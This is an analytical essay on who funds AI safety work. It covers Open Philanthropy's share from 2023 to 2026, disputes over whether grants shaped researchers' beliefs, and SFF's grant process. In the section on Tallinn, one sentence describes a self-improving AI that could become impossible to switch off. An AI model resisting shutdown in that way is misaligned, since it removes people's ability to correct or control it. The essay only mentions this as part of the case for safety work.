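Todd looked at the consequences as an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He guessed that many organisations in the excluded categories could seek only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that in the fund's latest round they faced a bar for cost-effectiveness 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants did. The fund had planned to give $5–15 million in the round and allocated more than $19 million, but funding gaps remained.

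The organisations that Good Ventures did support also depended on it heavily. Todd wrote that they often got 80% of their funding from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation". He put its share of all AI safety philanthropy at more than half. An organisation that dependent can't easily take up a project its main donor dislikes. Todd thought donors who diversified this funding could probably do somewhat more good per dollar than Good Ventures itself.

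Some of the funding gaps had causes other than donors' preferences. More than twenty think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people to assess technical research, so Todd thought it was probably underfunding that area. It could also easily miss small new groups or projects that needed money quickly. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns, so campaigns depend on individual donors or on organisations with a different legal status. New donors can therefore change the field even if they agree with Open Philanthropy about everything.

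Todd's recommendations also show that parts of the field could operate without Open Philanthropy's money, at least for a while. METR, which he called perhaps the leading organisation for testing dangerous AI capabilities, had received none recently and was secure in the short term. The Center for AI Safety, which he credited with some of the bigger successes in AI policy, was not receiving any either.

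Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy worked on AI governance and policy, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* on 14 November 2024 that most guesses he had heard about why the organisation refused particular opportunities were mistaken. He said it turned down most opportunities, for many reasons, and that sometimes another funder was a better fit. It also regularly advised more than twenty other philanthropists, he said, and in the previous year had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures to work on catastrophic risks, including to some groups that Good Ventures had dropped.

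Muehlhauser also denied that grantees had to agree with their funder. Open Philanthropy had supported hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Those grants are evidence against the critics' simplest charge, that the organisation funded only people who shared its views. They do not show how freely an organisation could dissent if it needed its grant renewed. Muehlhauser was also defending his own employer.

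When a reader then asked about conservative policy groups, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some of their advocacy. He argued that this hardly mattered, because he had millions of dollars available from other donors and could not find enough promising conservative projects. A critic answered that people were less likely to start such projects when they knew that the largest donor might refuse them. If the critic is right, the donor's preferences partly caused the shortage, and a funder can steer a field without rejecting anybody.

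### Whether the money backed the wrong beliefs about AI

Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy of steering the work in a different way, by basing its funding on mistaken beliefs. He believes that the organisation and much of effective altruism underestimated how soon powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to destroy humanity. He cites two reports by Open Philanthropy researchers. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared the computing power needed for AI with quantities from biology, put the median date for transformative AI about thirty years away. Joe Carlsmith's report put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI's chances of getting money would depend on views like these.

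He asked for evidence that people with more alarming views had controlled substantial grants before ChatGPT, not just that the organisation had tolerated dissent. He compared its measured forecasts to those of an expensively dressed expert on a sinking ship, who tells the passengers it has a 10% chance of going down within the week while someone else tries to get them into the lifeboats.

Several replies separated what Open Philanthropy believed from how it spent money. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in the LessWrong thread that most of its AI safety funding had targeted scenarios in which AI arrived earlier and was more dangerous than Yudkowsky described. Many of its staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios, even if they did not consider them the most likely. Karnofsky wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what the organisation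 should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He had thought a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 was quite enough to justify acting urgently.

Another researcher, whose work at an academic AI safety centre had been funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed with Yudkowsky's rough description of Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020, but thought those beliefs had made little difference to technical grants. He also recalled his frustration when an Open Philanthropy employee refused to tell him their opinion because they did not want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. He thought people deferred to Open Philanthropy more because they considered its staff good thinkers than because it had money. As a grantee, he may not have noticed his own deference. Still, his story about the employee is specific, and it shows a funder worrying about the influence that critics allege.

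Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought funders who expected AI to be distant and probably survivable would mostly get papers that did more harm than good, partly because of which applicants they chose and partly because researchers knew "where their bread is buttered". He even suspected that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had sensed which answers the funder wanted.

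Another participant had a good answer to that suspicion. In 2020, Cotra's report predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Superforecasters in a tournament held from June to October 2022 expected the largest runs to cost only $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. If the forecasters had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they should have predicted much faster progress. Open Philanthropy has also stated that it provided no funding specifically for that tournament. Yudkowsky conceded that he should shift somewhat towards the view that the forecasters had honestly been wrong.

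He made a similar complaint about an essay contest in which Open Philanthropy invited challenges to its views on AI. He said all the prize money went to essays arguing that AI would arrive later or pose less risk. Open Philanthropy had said when it announced the results that the winners did not represent its settled tastes and that other judges might reasonably have chosen differently. That caution is fair, but it does not explain why the winning essays leaned one way, if they did.

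On timing, AI's progress has supported Yudkowsky's side. The former grantee accepted that Cotra's original dates were too late, and Karnofsky now expects transformative AI decades earlier than he did in 2021. Matthew Barnett objected that Cotra had forecast software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. He considered this a very demanding threshold and thought around 2050 was still a reasonable estimate for reaching it. The forecasts of catastrophe are harder to judge because, as another commenter pointed out, we don't yet know whether humanity will survive.

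Some critics say that Open Philanthropy made people worry too much about AI, but Yudkowsky says its money and reputation made them worry too little. Both could be partly right if the grants brought more people into AI safety and also taught them a calmer view of the danger. But the people in this dispute already thought AI was extremely important, and they disagreed about which beliefs about it deserved money. Yudkowsky thinks that only ChatGPT broke the deadlock over taking the danger seriously. Because he is so hostile to Open Philanthropy, his account is useful support for the view that events changed minds when grants had not.

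His charge also makes it harder to claim that money only steered the work. AI's rank depends on how likely and how near people think a catastrophe is. If grants can push researchers towards estimating a 5% risk thirty years away, they can in principle also move AI up or down the list of causes.

Habryka also argued that the unusual work Good Ventures had dropped was what first attracted donors such as Tallinn, cryptocurrency founder Jed McCaleb and Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that they would have stayed away without it. If Habryka is right, choices about which AI projects to fund eventually affect how many people and donors put AI first.

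### What each claim predicts for 2023–2026

If arguments and visible progress explain AI's high rank, that rank should follow news about AI more closely than the dates of grants. After ChatGPT's release, concern should have grown at roughly the same time among Open Philanthropy's grantees and people who had never taken its money. Some new donors should have come from outside its circle and should be able to point to developments in AI that changed their minds. A long stall in AI progress would have been a harder test, because a ranking based on progress should then have slipped, but no such stall occurred.

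The growth in funding did test this view, because it made AI less neglected. Published rankings would be better evidence that arguments persuaded people if they included reasons why AI's importance or tractability had risen enough to offset this than if they only repeated the old order.

If money steers the work without setting the ranking, a change of funders should alter the mix of AI projects but not AI's rank above malaria. Conservative policy groups, campaigns and research on digital minds should grow as donors with different tastes or legal limits arrive. Groups that lost Good Ventures' support might shrink or find other donors, but they should not conclude that another cause is more pressing. Habryka fits this pattern. While accusing Good Ventures of blacklisting a whole community, he asked it to judge him by his effect on AI risk, a priority he said they shared. His case is a weak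 test because he was already so committed. Junior staff who joined an affected organisation shortly before the cuts would be a better one.

Good Ventures' return to funding work on digital minds in October 2025 offers another way to test how strongly money steers research. If research on digital minds grew faster where the foundation's grants went than where other donors had funded it all along, money would be a more likely explanation than a change in the arguments.

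## How much Open Philanthropy's share of funding changed

Critics and defenders of Open Philanthropy disagree about how AI's rank should change once the organisation funds a smaller share of AI safety work. That share probably fell in 2026, but there is no good evidence that it fell earlier. Much of the apparent fall in 2026 depends on money that other funders had not yet given by November. Open Philanthropy's own AI grants grew throughout.

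Nobody has published one series of funding totals that covers all four years. The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from funders' public grant databases. For 2025 and 2026, the fullest list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors fund publicly posted projects. The bulletin's 1 November version covers thirteen funders.

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Total counted | Share | What the total covers |
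|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46m | $80m | 57% | Three philanthropic funds |
| 2024 | $63.6m | $111m | 57% | Philanthropic funds and some government and company grants |
| 2025 | $409m | $566m | 72% | Philanthropic funds |
| 2026 (expected) | $1,000m | $1,852m | 54% | Philanthropic funds, mostly forecasts |

The totals used to calculate Open Philanthropy's share of funding cover different things, and several entries don't match the funders' own accounts. Taken at face value, they show the share holding steady, then rising sharply, then falling.

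### Two years at 57%

Open Philanthropy's share was the same in 2023 and 2024 only because the two totals cover different sources. The 2023 total includes only Open Philanthropy ($46 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, about $30 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($4.3 million), which puts Open Philanthropy's share at 57%. The 2024 total also includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, $9.9 million in research grants from OpenAI and $10.5 million from smaller sources. Counting only the three funds in the 2023 total, Open Philanthropy's share in 2024 was $63.6 million of $80.8 million, or 79%.

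A jump from 57% to 79% in one year is hard to believe, and it results partly from an SFF figure that appears too low. The grant databases show $19.9 million in SFF grants for 2024, of which $13.2 million went to AI. Manifund reports that SFF's homepage gives $41 million for that year across all causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the organisations that SFF recommended in 2025 and found that about 86% of the money went to AI. If the proportion was the same in 2024, SFF's AI funding that year was about $35 million.

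The database entry for Open Philanthropy is further off. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations) at $168 million, more than two and a half times the database figure.

The two numbers probably cover different work. The database count was meant to capture research on risks from advanced AI, and in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) put technical safety research at roughly $50 million for 2024. Most of the other $118 million presumably went to policy, security and training. Berger also wrote that the public database generally left out grants that Open Philanthropy recommended to donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed that year.

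With both entries corrected, Open Philanthropy's 2024 share is $168 million of $238 million, or 71%. That total omits Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Longview directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, so it must have directed less than $30 million in 2024. Adding the full $30 million lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 63%, so the true figure is probably between 63% and 71%.

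The 2023 figure can't be corrected in the same way, because Coefficient's announcement starts with 2024. The database count credits the Long-Term Future Fund with $3.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave it in 2023. Crediting the AI portion to Open Philanthropy instead raises its share from 57% to about 60%. If the databases missed as much of Open Philanthropy's AI work in 2023 as they did in 2024, its total would rise from $46 million to about $121 million, and its share of the three funds would be 78%. That is only a guess, but it makes 57% an unreliable baseline for any claim that the share later rose.

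### Checking the 2025 figure

The 2025 and 2026 totals are the sums of these entries in Manifund's list:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Forecasts by its staff |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target on a hiring page that Longview later removed |
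| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m | The upper limit of its plans for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation, a British and Swedish pooled fund | No figure | $100m | Its goal for the end of the year |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Recommendations from its main round, all causes |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund | $0 | $45m | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communications |
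| Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Pledges and part-year totals |
| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 is the sum of $324.3 million in grants from its Navigating Transformative AI fund and $85.0 million from a fund for other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* says the second fund supports work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. AI and biosecurity are still its main concerns, so some of its money surely helped AI safety and some did not. If none of that money counts, Coefficient's share for 2025 is 324 ÷ 482, or 67%.

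Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 total for AI at $351 million, which makes the share 69%. Other figures suggest that this total includes policy, although Coefficient Giving's description of it does not list policy alongside technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical safety, and its job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* attributes more than $140 million to the AI governance and policy team. That leaves at most $54 million for fieldbuilding and everything else, which is plausible. If the $351 million excluded policy, the true total would be higher, but fieldbuilding and security would have to account for $194 million, which is hard to fit into the two funds' grant lists.

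The other funders' entries need smaller corrections. Counting only the AI part of SFF's money would raise Coefficient's share by less than a percentage point. Manifund's table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The table also omits the Future of Life Institute, which granted $7 million that year. If Astralis gave $20 million of that in 2025, adding both funders to the version with the lowest Coefficient figure lowers Coefficient's share to 64%. The reasonable range for 2025 is therefore about 64% to 72%, almost the same as for 2024.

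Some money appears twice in the list. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, and both organisations' totals include that money. Removing that sum changes Coefficient's share by less than half a point. Guesswork matters more than this double counting. Manifund uses best guesses for funders that do not report their giving, and it has itemised only 9% of the money it attributes to the Tactical Opportunities Fund over the fund's lifetime.

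Coefficient adds grants to its database months after making them and seems to change the dates or categories of others, so its totals for past years can change. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for its catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million. Grants that haven't been added yet can also look like a decline in funding. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first described EA grantmaking as falling steadily since 2022, then added data that changed some of its conclusions. Coefficient later reported that 2025 had been its largest year yet.

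AI grants grew much more than forecasters had expected. Charles (2021), in *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the 2025 total. The estimate was $75.5 million when the question closed in May 2025. Coefficient's own total was more than four times that.

### The expected fall in 2026

Coefficient's expected share of 2026 funding is 54%, or $1 billion of $1.852 billion. The other twelve funders account for $852 million, so Coefficient provides more than half of the total only if more than $852 million of its $1 billion is for AI.

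The $1 billion may not all have been for AI. Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks, and Coefficient's job advertisement used the same figure for AI and biosecurity combined. If $150 million of it went to biosecurity, Coefficient's AI funding would be $850 million and its share would be just under 50%.

Later statements mostly remove that doubt. In May, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving expected to move around $1 billion to AI from Good Ventures alone, and more from other donors it advised. In September, Coefficient said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI portfolio, including $352 million in August. It counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far. The AI total also fits Coefficient's overall giving, which Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley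 $40 billion philanthropy boom* was on track to reach $2 billion across all causes.

Outsiders can trace only about half of the $1 billion. By November, the public database listed $241 million in 2026 grants from the main AI fund and $46 million from the catastrophic-risk fund. It did not list a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, or more than $70 million for the lab Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving's plans can also change quickly. In March, it warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

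Coefficient's 2026 figure also counts multi-year commitments in full, although the money will be spent over several years. Redwood will receive its grant over two years, and the research group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three. Spreading just those two grants over their terms reduces Coefficient's 2026 figure by $80 million and its share to 52%. A full count of payments would also have to include 2026 instalments of older grants, which can't be calculated from any funder's published totals.

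The forecasts for other funders are weaker than the forecast for Coefficient. In June the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview's $200 million comes from a page it has taken down. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview by doubling the rise in the total on Longview's website during the first half of 2026. The same version forecast $30 million from SFF and did not list Astralis. Yet it produced a share of about 56% for Coefficient, because the errors partly cancelled out.

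The table shows how the 2026 share responds when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Coefficient Giving | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures as listed | $1,000m | $1,852m | 54% |
| $150m of Coefficient's money goes to biosecurity | $850m | $1,702m | 50% |
| Longview moves $350m | $1,000m | $2,002m | 50% |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives only $130m | $1,000m | $1,732m | 58% |
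| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | $1,000m | $1,602m | 62% |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives $130m, Astralis $60m and Longview $75m | $1,000m | $1,567m | 64% |

The last row uses cautious figures for the three largest uncertain entries. Astralis had already mobilised more than $60 million by August, and $75 million is the amount Longview moved across all causes in 2025. Longview expected to give substantially more in 2026, so the row probably overstates Coefficient's share. But it shows that if the new money arrives late, the 2026 share could still be within the 2025 range.

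Coefficient's share of the whole field is expected to fall almost entirely because of funders that were new, small or missing from earlier counts. The most important is the OpenAI Foundation, whose $250 million accounts for more than a third of the other funders' expected growth. Five funders have figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026: Coefficient, Longview, SFF, Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund with its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. If we use Coefficient's own AI totals and count 86% of SFF's money, Coefficient's share of this group's funding was at least 70% in 2024 and 78% in 2025, and would be 79% in 2026, so the other established funders, taken together, are not catching up with it.

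### Moskovitz's money outside Coefficient Giving

Coefficient's share does not include all giving from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, because in 2026 Moskovitz also began giving through funds that other people run. He joined Jaan Tallinn, SFF's longtime funder, as a second funder of its main round. SFF recommended $63.1 million in that round, with $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, run by Habryka's organisation.

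Counting those gifts with Coefficient's grants brings the couple's expected share to about 56% (1,034 ÷ 1,852). This slightly overstates their share of AI safety funding, because some SFF grants go to other causes. Manifund lists BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making sizeable grants in 2026, as a separate funder with $11 million, but Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and later handed it a grant programme. Counting all of BlueDot's money as Coefficient's would raise the couple's share by less than a percentage point.

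These adjustments are small, but without them it is easy to misread the rise in SFF's giving from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026. All of that increase matches the arrival of Moskovitz's money, although other people now recommend how to spend it.

Donors who give their own money on Coefficient's advice would require the opposite correction. In 2025, Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes. By May 2026 it was advising dozens of AI safety funders, some of whom could give billions. Its influence over where money goes may therefore be falling more slowly than its share of funding.

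### Counting governments and companies

Philanthropy is only part of global spending on AI safety. A rough estimate for 2023 put the cost of safety teams at four AI companies (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture) at $32 million, with a range of $19–54 million. This was the likely number of safety staff multiplied by about twice their salaries, to allow for computing and other overheads. Adding the companies' spending, $11 million from academia and the National Science Foundation, and $2 million from smaller donors brings the total to $125 million. Open Philanthropy's $46 million is 37% of that total, or 31–41% across the range of estimates for the companies.

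In April 2023, the UK government also announced £100 million for a new AI taskforce. It is unclear how quickly the taskforce spent the money. If it spent $20 million a year, including that spending lowers Open Philanthropy's share of 2023 funding to 32%.

These percentages are probably too low, since the $46 million looks like an undercount. The corrected 2024 figures make a better comparison. If we add $32 million for companies and $20 million for the UK taskforce to the version that includes Longview, Open Philanthropy's share is $168 million of $320 million, or 53%. But the company estimate was a year old by then, and AI companies were growing fast.

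Government and company money would push Coefficient's share for later years below half if it exceeded Coefficient's lead over the other listed philanthropies combined. In 2025, Coefficient's $351 million gave it a lead of $194 million, about six times the 2023 estimate for company safety teams. Its expected lead in 2026 is only $148 million. The chipmaker NVIDIA alone has pledged computing time worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Governments and AI companies very probably spend much more than the remaining $98 million. By this broader measure, Coefficient is likely to supply less than half of the money in 2026, and it may not have supplied half in any of these years.

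The broader total is better for judging how much of the field depends on one funder, because a safety researcher employed by Google DeepMind can criticise Coefficient without risking a salary. The philanthropic total is more relevant to who shaped the effective altruist movement's ranking of causes. Much of the movement's own work, such as courses, conferences and career advice, has no obvious customer or government department to pay for it.

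### Why Open Philanthropy wanted more funders

A share of roughly two-thirds is consistent with both Todd's estimate of more than half and the "concentrated share" that Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its October 2025 call for more funders. Todd's 80% figure describes individual grantees. The field's funding can become more diverse while many grantees still depend on one donor.

In the same call for more funders, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, about twenty times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies they gave $450–750 million to AI safety and security in 2024. Open Philanthropy's $168 million would then be only 22–37% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with a share of more than half.

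The climate comparison may use a much wider definition of AI safety, or its multiple may be imprecise, so it deserves less weight than the funder-by-funder counts. Manifund's list reached only $566 million for 2025, after Open Philanthropy had more than doubled its AI giving. If the climate comparison uses the same definition as the 2024 counts, it can be right only if those counts missed at least $180 million from other donors.

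Coefficient Giving had practical reasons for wanting to provide a smaller share of funding. A policy group's funders affect how others see it, so right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre donors and European groups from European ones. Many leading grantees also wanted to get less than half their money from any single source. Coefficient Giving's staff said they could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety.

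A grantee may limit its dependence on Good Ventures by accepting only as much from it as from all other donors. This creates an informal match, because each dollar from a new donor lets Good Ventures, the largest donor, give about one more. Open Philanthropy also sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches. Matching at that rate moves its share of funding towards half but cannot take it below half, so a falling share is partly the result of Coefficient's own arrangements.

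In May 2026, the writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes helped SFF choose its grants, asked why promising organisations still lacked funds when Coefficient had so much to spend. Muehlhauser replied that some were trying to diversify their funding, and that money from other sources was still harder to find. He said others were waiting for his overstretched staff to assess them, and others could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.

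### When the share fell

Coefficient's share of philanthropic funding probably fell for the first time in 2026. Reasonable counts put it at 63–71% for 2024 and 64–72% for 2025. Those ranges are too close to show whether the share rose, and the 2023 data are too poor to include in the comparison. The most likely figure for 2026 is a little over half. The share could end the year above 60% if the newest donors give slowly, or just under half if Longview moves as much money as Manifund once expected. We can't date a fall in Coefficient's share of the broader total, which includes company and government spending, because nobody has estimated that spending consistently from year to year.

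Coefficient's AI funding grew even as its share of the total fell. Its AI commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with $1 billion or more expected after that. If its grants keep AI the top priority by paying for jobs, that influence has never been stronger, and AI's rank in 2026 is not evidence of where it would rank without that influence.

For people afraid to criticise their funder, the amount of money available elsewhere matters more than the funder's share of the total. Other philanthropists on Manifund's list gave about $157 million in 2025 and expect to give up to $852 million in 2026. Even if much of that arrives late, a researcher who loses Coefficient's support now has far more places to apply, provided those funders make their own decisions.

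## How independent the new foundations and government institutes are

A funder can be independent of Open Philanthropy in one respect and close to it in another. Jaan Tallinn's fortune, unlike Open Philanthropy's main funding, did not come from Facebook, but several people who have helped him spend it come from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Judging a funder's independence therefore requires checking separately whose money it gives, who chooses the grants, and how it came to fund AI.

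The checks address different parts of the critics' charge. Whether grantees feel free to speak depends mainly on who controls the money now. The donors' history matters most for the older question of what put AI first. If a donor was worried about AI before Open Philanthropy existed, Open Philanthropy's money can't have caused that worry. A donor's choice of AI is also better evidence about the ranking if the donor compared AI with malaria than if they only ever considered AI.

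Most of the funders that grew between 2023 and 2026 are fairly independent of effective altruism in their funding but less so in their staffing, and hardly any of them seem to have compared AI safety with other causes.

### Jaan Tallinn's route to AI

Tallinn is the clearest case of a large donor who did not need Open Philanthropy to tell him about AI. He is an Estonian programmer who made his first fortune as a co-founder of Skype and then invested in other technology companies. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reports that Tallinn keeps most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. He was an early investor in DeepMind and later in Anthropic, so his money is not wholly separate from the AI industry.

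Kahn traces Tallinn's fear of AI to his investment in DeepMind. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* instead traces it to a series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. After reading them, Tallinn emailed Yudkowsky that preparing for AI smarter than people was "one of the top tasks for humanity". They met at a Panera Bread near San Francisco and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn wrote a $5,000 cheque to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

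Tallinn's recollection fits the second account. He recalls being persuaded by the argument about recursive self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 and Yudkowsky set out on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. An AI that can improve its own design might become better at making improvements, and keep improving until nobody can switch it off. The dates also fit, since Tallinn was already speaking at a Singularity Institute event in 2010, the year DeepMind began.

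On either account, Tallinn was worried about AI years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015. That grant helped fund a call for research proposals from the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. In this case, an existing donor's circle influenced Open Philanthropy.

He is much less independent of effective altruism. At one of the movement's conferences in 2018, he told people who wanted to support AI safety to follow 80,000 Hours' advice, which he expected to be better than his own. He and many leading effective altruists had also learned about the danger from the same small group of writers. They therefore did not reach their shared view independently, although no Open Philanthropy grant produced it.

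His giving has also followed his wealth. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which he gives much of his money, started in 2019. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds worth about $5.4 million in 2020, $19.4 million in 2021 and $18.1 million in 2022. The largest proportional increase came in 2021, a boom year for cryptocurrency and the year before ChatGPT was released.

*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) describes a five-year pledge that tied his giving to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2024, he committed to give at least the value of 20,000 ether at the year's lowest price, $2,100. The minimum was therefore $42 million, and he funded $51 million in grants. Because the pledge used this formula, his budget didn't depend on another funder's strategy.

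### How SFF turns opinions into grants

SFF recruits a temporary panel of evaluators, whom it calls Recommenders, rather than having programme staff pick grants as Coefficient Giving does. It then uses software to combine the panel's opinions. SFF calls this the S-Process, short for "simulation process".

The evaluators give estimates instead of voting. Each one judges how much good an applicant would do with its first dollar, and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. Suppose an evaluator rates the first dollar at 10 for group X and 5 for group Y, and thinks the value falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000 for X and $100,000 for Y. If she had $150,000 to allocate and nobody else gave to either group, the software would send $125,000 to X and $25,000 to Y. Another dollar would then be worth 3.75 to either group, so moving money between them wouldn't do more good.

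Each evaluator has a simulated budget. The 2021 version of the process cycled through the budgets, each time allocating $1,000 to the applicant that budget's evaluator valued most at that point. The evaluators met several times to debate and revise their valuations.

Tallinn does something similar with the evaluators who direct his money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), he sets a curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values deferring to that person as they direct more of his money. In one 2021 round, the evaluator he trusted with the most money directed about twice as much as the one he trusted with the least. Since 2024 the software has also created a "synthetic mean" evaluator, whose recommendations are based on the average of everyone's curves.

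The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledges in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) that the design favours projects that at least one person is excited about. In 2025, for example, SFF recommended $1.607 million for MIRI, of which $1.561 million came from the three evaluators on the Freedom Track, a panel concerned with how AI could concentrate authority. The six evaluators on the Main Track recommended only $46,000, perhaps partly because two of them, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, and evaluators have not been allowed to fund groups with which they have a conflict of interest.

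A year earlier, a different panel had recommended $54,000 for MIRI. An organisation that one Coefficient Giving programme officer dislikes may have no one else there to apply to, but at SFF it can try again with the next year's evaluators.

But Tallinn keeps a lot of control. In 2021 he drew up the list of possible evaluators himself, aiming for varied perspectives, and the final selection was partly random. He can adjust the final grants and may fund things the process did not endorse.

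Jaan Tallinn also has some control over which applications reach the evaluators. More than 95% of the applications they considered in past rounds had already won a Speculation Grant, a smaller and faster award. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes the people who approve those awards as "trusted individuals, chosen by Jaan Tallinn or an SFF Advisor". Manifund counts about 40 of them, a large group by the standards of AI safety but one backed by a single donor. Each has $400,000–500,000 to hand out.

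### Whether SFF's choices differ from Open Philanthropy's

The best evidence of SFF's independence is where its money went after Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in June 2024. Todd's list of affected organisations included MIRI, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFF recommended about $1.1 million for the three in its 2024 round and $3.7 million in 2025, although about half of the 2025 amount depended on other donors giving too. Their share of SFF's total nearly doubled, even as that total grew from $19 million to $34 million.

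Tallinn's stated priorities also differ in tone from the measured forecasts that Yudkowsky complained about. They include speed limits on AI, liability laws, data centre certification, committees with a veto, and off-switches. A researcher who thinks Coefficient Giving is too calm about AI has a fair chance of a sympathetic reading at SFF.

SFF's evaluators are less distinct from the effective altruist circle. In 2024 they included Todd, whose former organisation received Open Philanthropy funding, and Scott Alexander. MIRI's leaders were evaluators in 2025. For its Fairness Track, SFF also recruited researchers from outside this circle, such as Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Irene Solaiman, who are known for work on AI's present social effects. That track's evaluators recommended only $1.8 million of the $34.3 million in 2025, while the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $14 million.

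In 2026, SFF began consulting a panel of nine outside organisations about disputed grants. It named four of them, the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had funded the first three. The panel has no vote, and its members don't necessarily share their funder's opinions. Still, applicants can't count on keeping a controversial proposal from people with ties to Coefficient Giving.

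SFF's grants are weak evidence of how AI would fare against other causes. About 86% of its 2025 funding went to AI, and most of the rest went to biosecurity or to small projects in areas such as forecasting and longevity. Its mission, the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, already excludes most global health work.

In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach causes that earlier rounds had neglected. It set aside $2–4 million for each round and gave each its own specialist evaluators. A climate project in its themed round therefore competed with other climate projects. Nobody had to decide whether the next million dollars would do more good there or in AI safety, which is the comparison effective altruists make when they rank causes.

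### Moskovitz joins SFF

SFF clearly met the funding test for independence until 2026, because Tallinn was the only funder of its 2024 and 2025 rounds. Dustin Moskovitz then joined him and supplied 46% of the money recommended in the 2026 main round.

This makes a grantee's accounts harder to interpret. An organisation that received $1 million from Coefficient Giving and $1 million from SFF would have got 73% of that money from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, if Moskovitz paid the average share of the SFF grant. Yet it would seem to have cut its dependence on its main donor to half.

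Moskovitz's arrival did less to weaken SFF's independence in choosing grants, because SFF's evaluators made the recommendations and Coefficient Giving's staff did not run the round. He had said in 2024 that he wanted other people to take on unusual work that he could not defend personally, and giving through SFF may be a way to help them do so. It would be useful to check whether his share of the money reached organisations that Good Ventures had dropped. If it only paid for groups that Coefficient Giving would have supported anyway, it increased SFF's budget without adding much variety.

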